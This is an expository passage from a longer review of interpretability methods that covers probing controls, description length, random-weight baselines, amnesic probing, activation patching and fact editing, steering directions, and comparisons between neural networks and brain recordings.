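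In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity contradicted other evidence. The paper's method, which obtains labels by prompting the language model, reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. This small gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the study's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. The activations also contribute, because they contain the word identity that the probe needs to look up a random label.

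The objections are strongest against using selectivity to choose the best probe or layer. The control task is still useful for detecting when a probe could have reached its accuracy by memorizing words.

### Description length

Voita and Titov measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that one person has both the activations and the labels and must send the labels to someone who has only the activations. The easier it is to predict the labels from the activations, the shorter the message can be. Its length in bits is the description length.

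In the version they call the online code, both people train the same probe as the message proceeds. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any help from the probe. Both train a probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and n₁ examples in the first block,

description length = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

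The sum covers all later examples, and p is the probability that the current probe assigned to the correct label.

For example, suppose a researcher has 100 words, each a noun or a verb. The first 10 labels take one bit each to encode. On layer A, a probe trained on those 10 words gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each of the next 30 words and, after retraining, 0.95 for each of the last 60. The total is 10 + 4.6 + 4.4 = 19.0 bits. On layer B, the probe reaches only 0.6 on the middle 30 words but also reaches 0.95 on the last 60. The total is 10 + 22.1 + 4.4 = 36.5 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the probe on layer A needed fewer examples.

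The other version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to transmit both the probe's weights and the labels. A probe that must memorize many words needs more complex weights, so its message is longer. The table gives the results for parts of speech in ELMo, with the variational code length in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
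|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones. Each word has the same vector in every sentence at that layer, which helps with the control task, where a word always gets the same random label, but not with words like "run," which can be a noun or a verb. The random labels still needed a much longer code. Unlike accuracy, code length also changed little with the probe's size or random starting point.

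Layer 1 is best for parts of speech by description length, while layer 2 is best by selectivity. The difference again comes from the control task. Random labels need longer codes as word identity fades, so the gap between the random and real code lengths is larger at layer 2 (509) than at layer 1 (385). A researcher who wants to know where parts of speech are easiest to learn should compare the code lengths for the real labels.

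The variational and online codes sometimes give different results. Voita and Titov report that layer 2 of the trained ELMo was worse than layer 1 on each of seven language tasks, but in their online results layer 2 was slightly better on two, naming entities and classifying relations. For deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was longer in the trained network than in one with random weights (56.8 against 54.3), while the online code was shorter in the trained network (55 against 65). Small differences in description length therefore need the same caution as small differences in accuracy.

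### Random networks and a dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some points in its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, because many of its methods also return plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

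Its test for probes is simple. The researcher gives the network random weights B times, trains a probe on each copy, and counts how many score at least as high as the probe on the trained network. Then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The researcher can run the test separately for every layer.

The study first used BERT's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives different words different activations, so their average over a review can reveal which words it contains. But the test used 1,000 sentences, and each layer of this version of BERT has 768 activations. With more training data, probes on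 the trained layers might have done significantly better than those on the random copies.

For parts of speech, only the middle layers give higher probe accuracy than the random copies. This comparison measures only what training has added, so the other layers may still contain the information, much of which is already in the word vectors and survives random layers.

A third experiment kept the trained word vectors of the small language model Pythia-160M and randomized only the layers above them. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. The trained layers improved only slightly on the word vectors. Their advantage over the random layers was statistically clear in the last layers, but the word vectors already supplied most of what the probe could decode.

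Randomizing the whole network changes too much at once to test a claim about a particular layer. The study also suggests randomizing one block at a time, which would show whether a property depends on that block's training. Another suggestion is to rotate the activations at random, but this cannot test a linear probe with the usual penalty, because the probe's weights can rotate with them and give the same score.

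### Simple features can dominate a layer

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. Both features had the same role in the last layer before the output, because a single linear step read each of them out.

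*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in that layer's activations, while the hard one explained about 5%. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. How often a feature occurred in the training data also affected how much variance it explained.

This matters more for comparisons with the brain than for most probes. A probe trained on labels for the hard feature could read it from the layer almost perfectly, just as the network's output does. But a researcher who keeps only the first few principal components before predicting EEG may discard the hard feature. Representational similarity analysis can miss it too. In the 2025 comparison, networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different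 from those that computed only the hard one.

A late speech layer could therefore compute something about words and still match the EEG mainly because of simple features. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such biases might help explain why networks with quite different architectures often match brain recordings about equally well.

In the 2024 experiments, a linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so a high score for a simple property may not be evidence of anything the network learned in training.

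### Changing the rules behind the text

A control task changes the labels but doesn't show how the language model would have behaved if those labels had been true. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) addresses this in an artificial world where the rules that produced the text are known.

Researchers trained a language model with 350 million parameters on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training example contained the starting grid, the final grid and the program, but not the grids in between. They then probed the model for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each command.

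A probe might work these out from the commands by itself. As a control, Jin and Rinard calculated the states that the same programs would produce if the commands had different meanings, for instance if "turn right" meant "turn left" and "move" meant "turn right." These labels should be as easy for a probe to learn, but the language model had trained only on the original rules. Their corrected score is

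accuracy on the real states − accuracy on the altered states

The corrected scores were positive for all their probes, so the model had learned something about states it never saw during training.

The correction also reversed the ranking of two groups of states. The first group came from steps 6 to 10, which the model had seen as final grids in training, and the second came from earlier and later steps. With a two-hidden-layer probe, raw accuracy was about 51% for the first group and 58% for the second, but the corrected scores were 15 and 7 points. The probe itself apparently accounted for more of the accuracy on the second group.

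The corrected scores depend on which rules are altered. When Jin and Rinard swapped only "turn left" and "turn right," the scores fell to around zero, which they attribute to the altered states being nearly the same as the real ones, often just mirror images. They also averaged the activations over all layers, so the experiment does not show how the layers compare, though a researcher could repeat it layer by layer.

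The method is hard to apply to ordinary language. Applying it to parts of speech, for example, would require knowing what English would look like if a noun such as "dog" were an adverb.

### Availability with controls

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. This is too strong, because a control task that assigns random labels to words tests only whether the probe can memorize words.

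Suppose a researcher probes for past tense, and 90% of the past-tense sentences come from news articles while 90% of the present-tense ones come from chats. A probe that detects only the type of text will be right 90% of the time. It may also do poorly on random word labels and so appear very selective. But it would always be wrong on past-tense chats and present-tense news, so testing these combinations would reveal the mistake, while adding more examples of the original mixture would not. The researcher can also test a much smaller model on the same prompts. If it does as well, that suggests the answer can be inferred from the wording.

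*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) takes the more moderate view that control tasks can help separate information in the activations from what the probe learned, and that with proper controls even complex probes may be justified. If a probe passes these controls on new words and on cases that separate rival properties, its accuracy is good evidence that the property is available at that layer. Comparing the model to copies with random weights then shows how much of that is due to training.

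## Finding out what a layer computes

A probe that passes every control can still decode a property from a layer that did not compute it, because the residual stream carries earlier results forward. To find the layer that computed it, a researcher can examine what each layer adds to the stream.

### Written at layer 3, easiest to read at layer 9

Suppose a language model has 12 layers, and layer 3 computes whether the subject and verb of a sentence agree in number. It adds 1 to one column of the residual stream if they agree and −1 if they don't. No later layer erases this result. For simplicity, the probe reads only this column.

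The column also holds content that is unrelated to agreement and varies from sentence to sentence. Layers 4 to 9 happen to cancel some of this content, and layers 10 to 12 add more. If this content is normally distributed, its standard deviation determines how often it keeps the probe from detecting the result.

| After layer | Standard deviation of other content | Probe on the running total | Probe on what this layer adds |
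|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 84% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.7 | 92% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 98% | 50% |
| 12 | 0.8 | 89% | 50% |

Probing the running total gives the usual layer profile, which peaks at layer 9. But layer 9 only makes existing information about agreement easier to read. Each layer's own contribution is the total after that layer minus the total before it, and probing these contributions picks out layer 3.

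A probe can also find agreement in the contribution of a layer that didn't compute it. If layer 7 copied the result into another column, a probe would find agreement in layer 7's contribution. If layer 10 erased the result, it would have to add −1 when the subject and verb agree and 1 when they don't, so a probe could read agreement perfectly from layer 10's contribution. A researcher therefore has to check whether an earlier layer already supplied the property and whether each contribution strengthens or cancels it.

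### Predicting fMRI from what attention adds

Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with brain recordings in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*. They used fMRI from 63 people who had each listened to about 13 minutes of stories, and ran the transcripts through a 12-layer BERT model. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which gather information from other words in parallel. The researchers predicted the fMRI responses once from the outputs of the heads and once from the running total.

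With all layers combined, the running total and the heads' outputs predicted brain responses about equally well. When each layer was tested separately, scores for the running total rose with depth in most language regions and peaked in the late-middle or final layers. Scores for the heads' outputs peaked earlier, at layer 7.2 on average compared with 8.9 for the running total, and changed about twice as much from one layer to the next.

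Kumar and colleagues attribute this to accumulation in the running total, because a regression on one layer's heads can use only those heads' output.

This separation is incomplete because the heads' outputs leave out the feed-forward step. Heads also collect information from the residual streams of other words, so a head in layer 7 may pass on something that layer 3 computed for an earlier word. The heads' outputs also change more slowly over time than the residual stream, which could help them predict a slow signal such as fMRI. Kumar and colleagues warn that good predictions don't make the heads a mechanistic model of how the cortex processes language.

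Persistence could also explain why the English HuBERT's profile in the two-talker EEG study was nearly flat. If the early layers supply most of the information that predicts the EEG and later layers preserve it, layer 12 will score almost as well as layer 5. Predicting the same EEG from only what each layer adds would test this. If persistence is the explanation, those scores should fall much more steeply with depth.

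### From availability to use

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that probes could decode a randomly inserted property. It also tested a real property, verb tense, in networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One version of the task used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the answer.

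They probed these networks for tense and compared them with networks trained on the same number of unrestricted pairs. In one architecture, probe accuracy was 82.8% when tense did not vary in training, and so was useless for the task, and 82.9% when it did vary. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information about tense came from the networks' starting word vectors. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 61 and 64% but was still about the same whether or not tense varied in training.

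These were small networks from before transformers became standard, and the researchers probed one vector per sentence instead of a series of layers. Still, the result shows that a network doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can detect with high accuracy. To test whether BERT uses particular properties, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed them from its activations in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) and measured how well it could still predict words.

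They first trained a linear probe for the property. If w is a direction the probe relies on, scaled to length 1, they replaced the activations h with

h′ = h − (h · w)w

For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). They trained a new probe on the result, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

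The table shows results for BERT's last layer, which has 768 activations. Before any removal, the model predicted about 94% of words correctly. This figure is high because the model could see the words it was predicting.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
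| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information didn't hurt the model's predictions. Removing information about parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. For grammatical links, the comparison with random directions is much less informative, because removing the links means removing 738 of 768 directions, which ruins the predictions whichever directions they are. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from removing the property, though six is too few to measure a correlation well.

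Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and let the rest of the network run, once with the words visible and once with each predicted word masked, as in most of BERT's training. With masked words, removing part-of-speech information hurt predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only near the last layer. With visible words, probes could read it with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Removing it hurt predictions most at layer 11, although the pipeline account of BERT places parts of speech first.

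These profiles also don't directly measure where the network uses a property, because later layers can rebuild it. When the researchers removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with words visible, probes on the layers after it lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. When they removed them from a layer in the second half, the probes lost 17 to 46 points. If removing a property from an early layer does little damage, the network may therefore have recovered the property rather than had no use for it.

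The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and it removes correlated information too. Elazar and colleagues tested for this side effect by adding the true labels back and retraining the output step. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy returned to 97%, so losing these labels could explain the earlier drop. For grammatical links, it reached only 74%, which suggests that the procedure had removed other information as well.

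### Activation patching

Instead of removing information, a researcher can transfer it from one run of the network to another. This is called activation patching. The version known as causal tracing works as follows for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the prompt normally, save the activations at every layer and token, and record the probability of "Seattle."
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle," so that the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
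3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and token, overwrite the activations with those saved in step 1. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability returns.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other layers and tokens.

The score in step 4 is

recovery = (P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_clean − P_noisy)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one. If restoring the activations at some layer raised it to 0.462, the recovery would be 0.461 of the 0.922 lost, or 50%.

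High recovery shows that the restored activations carry information the later layers can use to produce the answer, but not that the patched layer produced that information. If the researcher overwrites the running total, a patch at layer 9 also restores everything layers 1 to 8 added for that token.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, therefore also patched the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps separately. A single layer's output usually has little effect, so they restored several neighboring layers at once, as did Hase and colleagues. This makes the effect easier to detect but harder to locate. With a window of five layers, a peak at layer 6 could come from any layer from 4 to 8.

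Patching a layer's inputs can show what the layer does with them. In the invented network, layer 3 receives the subject's number and the verb's number and outputs whether they agree. For "The keys are on the table," a researcher could replace only the subject's number at the input to layer 3 with the value from "The key is on the table." If this description of layer 3 is right, its contribution should change from 1 to −1. Replacing both numbers should leave it at 1. If all four combinations of singular and plural give the expected result across many sentences, the researcher has evidence that layer 3 compares the two numbers, which a probe of layer 3 alone can't provide.

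### Tracing a fact and editing it

ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, changes the weights of one feed-forward step so that the model gives a new answer. Its developers chose the layer using causal tracing. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layer where the tracing effect is strongest.

Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They edited each fact at several layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13).

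One weakness of the first result is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact, for which the choice of layer explained much less of the variance. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2%.

They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, tracing shows where information about the fact is during a normal run, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact at that layer.

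Later work mostly supports the finding that tracing poorly predicts the best layer to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that confirmed this in more models, and proposes using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, to choose the layer. Park and Jo found that tracing and editing identified overlapping but not identical ranges of layers, so they chose which layers to edit by testing them directly.

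The traced layer can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the phrasing. These are single examples, but they cast doubt on any claim that a fact is located at one layer.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favorable result for tracing. In Gemma 3, editing the layers chosen by tracing beat editing the last three layers on four of five measures, usually by less than half a percentage point. But the last layers may be a weak baseline, since the last layer was the worst one to edit in GPT-J.

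### Redundancy and unnatural activations

Networks often have more than one way to produce the same output. Suppose layers 3 and 7 both write the same property to the residual stream in two networks, A and B. Either copy is enough for A to produce the correct answer, but B requires both.

| Intervention | Network A: either copy is enough | Network B: both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove layer 3's copy | Still correct | Wrong |
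| Remove both copies | Wrong | Wrong |
| Restore only layer 3's copy in a noisy run | Correct | Still wrong |
| Restore both copies in a noisy run | Correct | Correct |

Layer 3 contributes to the answer in both networks, but a researcher would miss this in network A by only removing the layer's copy, and in network B by only restoring it. Using both methods, and testing pairs of layers as well as single ones, makes this mistake less likely.

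Redundancy can also make an arbitrary location look special. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) revisits an earlier finding about truthfulness in a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Researchers had used probes to find the 16 heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

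That apparently strong evidence for the chosen heads weakened when Wang and Veitch trained the interventions to work as well as possible. Random heads then often did just as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the effect of training the whole model to be truthful. Of 24 heads that they drew at random and tested one at a time, five worked as well, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

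An optimized intervention can introduce behavior that the head never controlled, so its success shows that the model can be steered from that location, but not that the model normally represents truthfulness there. The chosen heads kept a small advantage when the researchers measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the answers the model wrote.

Interventions can also create activations that the network never encounters in normal use. In causal tracing, for example, Park and Jo set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the subject's embeddings. The output may then change because later layers malfunction, not because a particular property is missing. Replacing "Space Needle" with the name of another real landmark avoids embeddings that match no word, but a patch would still mix activations from two different sentences.

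### One behavior from probe to intervention

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) combines several of these methods to study one behavior of Llama 3.3 70B. It starts with 100 requests that conflict mildly with values a model usually learns in training, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. Llama answered 42 of them with a clarifying question instead of the requested text. A panel of other language models labeled the responses by majority vote.

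Jalal-Kamali first tested whether the activations predicted this choice before the model wrote anything, training a probe on every fourth layer of the model's 80, at the last token of the prompt. Because the probe had 8,192 activations and only 100 examples, all scores came from held-out requests, and the penalty was chosen by a separate round of cross-validation within the training data. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two kinds of response, so guessing gives 0.5.

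Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. To see how high the same procedure would score by chance, Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer. From layer 16 onward, the real score was higher than all 200 shuffled scores, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005. At layer 0, the real score was not clearly better than the shuffled scores.

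The probe might have detected something about the requests that had nothing to do with Llama's decision. As a control, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, which had not written any of the responses. This probe reached 0.72, probably because ambiguous requests are more likely to lead to a clarifying question. Much of the accuracy of the probe on the larger model could therefore come from the wording. The remaining 14 points may reflect the larger model's decision, but that model might also represent the wording in more detail.

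Jalal-Kamali then intervened on the model's activations, using half of the requests to find a direction and the other half to test it. The direction was the average activation at layer 40 for requests that had led to clarifying questions minus the average for those that had not, scaled to length 1. During each test response, Jalal-Kamali added a multiple of this direction to the residual stream at layer 40.

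| Multiple added | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a clarifying question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Activations at this layer had a typical length of 12.1, so the largest changes were about as large as the activations. The responses stayed fluent, but changes this large could still push the network into an unusual state. The smaller changes are less likely to do this, and they had effects in the same direction.

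Adding the direction shows that it can cause the behavior, but not that the model relies on it. Jalal-Kamali therefore removed it at all 80 layers, with the same formula that Elazar and colleagues used for a single direction. Clarifying questions then appeared in 9 of the 50 test responses, down from 21. When the two halves of the requests switched roles, the count fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left the counts at 19 and 23, respectively.

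The random control is somewhat weak because a random direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions accounts for only 1/8,192 of the activations' squared length on average, and the fitted direction probably accounts for more. A fairer control would remove a direction unrelated to clarifying questions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the fitted one. Still, removing the random direction changed the wording of most responses without changing their type, so the control was informative.

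The experiment provides good evidence that Llama uses this direction in determining whether to ask a clarifying question. The questions that remained after removal suggest that other information also plays a part. The experiment doesn't show which layer determines the outcome. The removal affected every layer at once, and Jalal-Kamali did not compare layer 40 with other layers, choosing it because it lies in the middle of the high-scoring range and leaves half the network to act on the change. The flat profile up to layer 76 doesn't identify the layer either, because a result written to the residual stream by around layer 36 and left in place would produce the same profile.

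A researcher could take each layer's own contribution from a request that led to a clarifying question and patch it into a similar request that did not. Small effects from many layers would suggest that the decision to ask builds up gradually.

### Interventions with brain recordings

Researchers can insert recorded brain activity into a network, though they can't overwrite a listener's brain activity as precisely as they can a network's activations. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, did this for vision. They argue that if a brain region and a layer do the same job, the network should still reach the right answer when the region's activity replaces the layer's activations.

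They used two sets of human fMRI recordings, one set of recordings from electrodes in monkeys, and VGG-16, an image-recognition network. For each brain region and network layer, they fitted a linear mapping from the region's response to an image to the layer's activations for the same image. They then mapped the region's responses to new images, inserted the results at that layer, and ran the remaining layers to identify the object.

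Every region worked best with a late layer, even the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process input from the eyes. When Sexton and Love analyzed the same monkey recordings with an ordinary encoding model, they instead found the familiar pattern in which early regions match early layers and late regions match late layers.

Sexton and Love explain this by feedback from later regions. Most of the activity in an early region may follow simple features of the image, which determine the region's prediction score. A smaller part may carry information about the object fed back from later regions, and this part matters most for identifying the object. The timing in the monkeys was consistent with this account, since information about the object appeared to flow first from the later region to the earlier one.

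Early layers might also do badly because they need more detailed input than brain recordings provide. In response, Sexton and Love showed that the network tends to reduce added noise from layer to layer, and that early layers worked best when the inserted data came from the image itself. But image data contain no measurement noise, so this second test doesn't fully answer the objection. The task also favors information about object categories. As with decoding from the retina, a network can identify an object from a region's activity even if the brain doesn't use that activity to do so.

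Researchers could try a similar experiment with speech by inserting mapped brain activity into the layers of Whisper's encoder and checking whether the decoder writes the words the person heard. Scalp EEG may contain too little information for this, so recordings from the surface of the brain would be better to start with.

A researcher can also choose the stimuli, using an encoding model to search a large collection of recordings for those that should evoke an especially strong or weak response, then playing them to new listeners. To compare two layers, the researcher would look for recordings on which their predictions differ. If layer 5 predicts a strong response to a sentence and layer 12 a weak one, the listener's EEG can show which prediction is better much more clearly than it could with ordinary speech, for which both layers predict nearly the same signal. The chosen recordings should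 have matching loudness, or the test may again only compare how well the layers track sound. Extreme examples may also sound odd and evoke surprise or extra attention that neither layer represents.

In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) further trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 to predict fMRI responses to stories. The upper-middle layers best predicted responses in brain regions associated with meaning before this tuning, and the late layers did afterward. Probes for phonemes also came to perform best in the late layers, while probes for the sound's spectrum still performed best in the early and middle layers.

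Moussa and Toneva conclude that tuning gives the networks a more brain-like hierarchy. But they trained the networks to predict fMRI responses from their final output, which directly optimized the last layers for predicting the brain. The late peak for fMRI is therefore partly a result of the training setup. The change in the phoneme probes is more informative, although training wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe speech, without any brain data, also made its last layers better at encoding words. Tuning a network on fMRI responses matched to the wrong stretches of the story would show how much of the change depends on the brain responses themselves.

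Merlin and Toneva (2026) included such a control in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, where they trained models in the opposite direction. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model to keep predicting words while making their activations less useful for predicting fMRI. The control models went through the same training, but with the fMRI images in shuffled order. Merlin and Toneva then compared the models on more than 200 language tasks.

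The models trained away from the brain data did worse overall. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it was not significant with one of the two fMRI data sets (p = 0.055), and the results with the other were inconsistent. Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to brain activity is necessary for a model to retain its linguistic ability.

A simpler explanation is that brain responses to a story depend on its words and grammar, so removing whatever predicts those responses also removes information about them. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffled images give the training no consistent information to remove. Training a model to remove what predicts another signal that depends on language, such as people's reading times, would show whether brain data are special. The language tasks also probed the models' activations, so the lower scores show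 that less linguistic information was available, not that the models had stopped using it.
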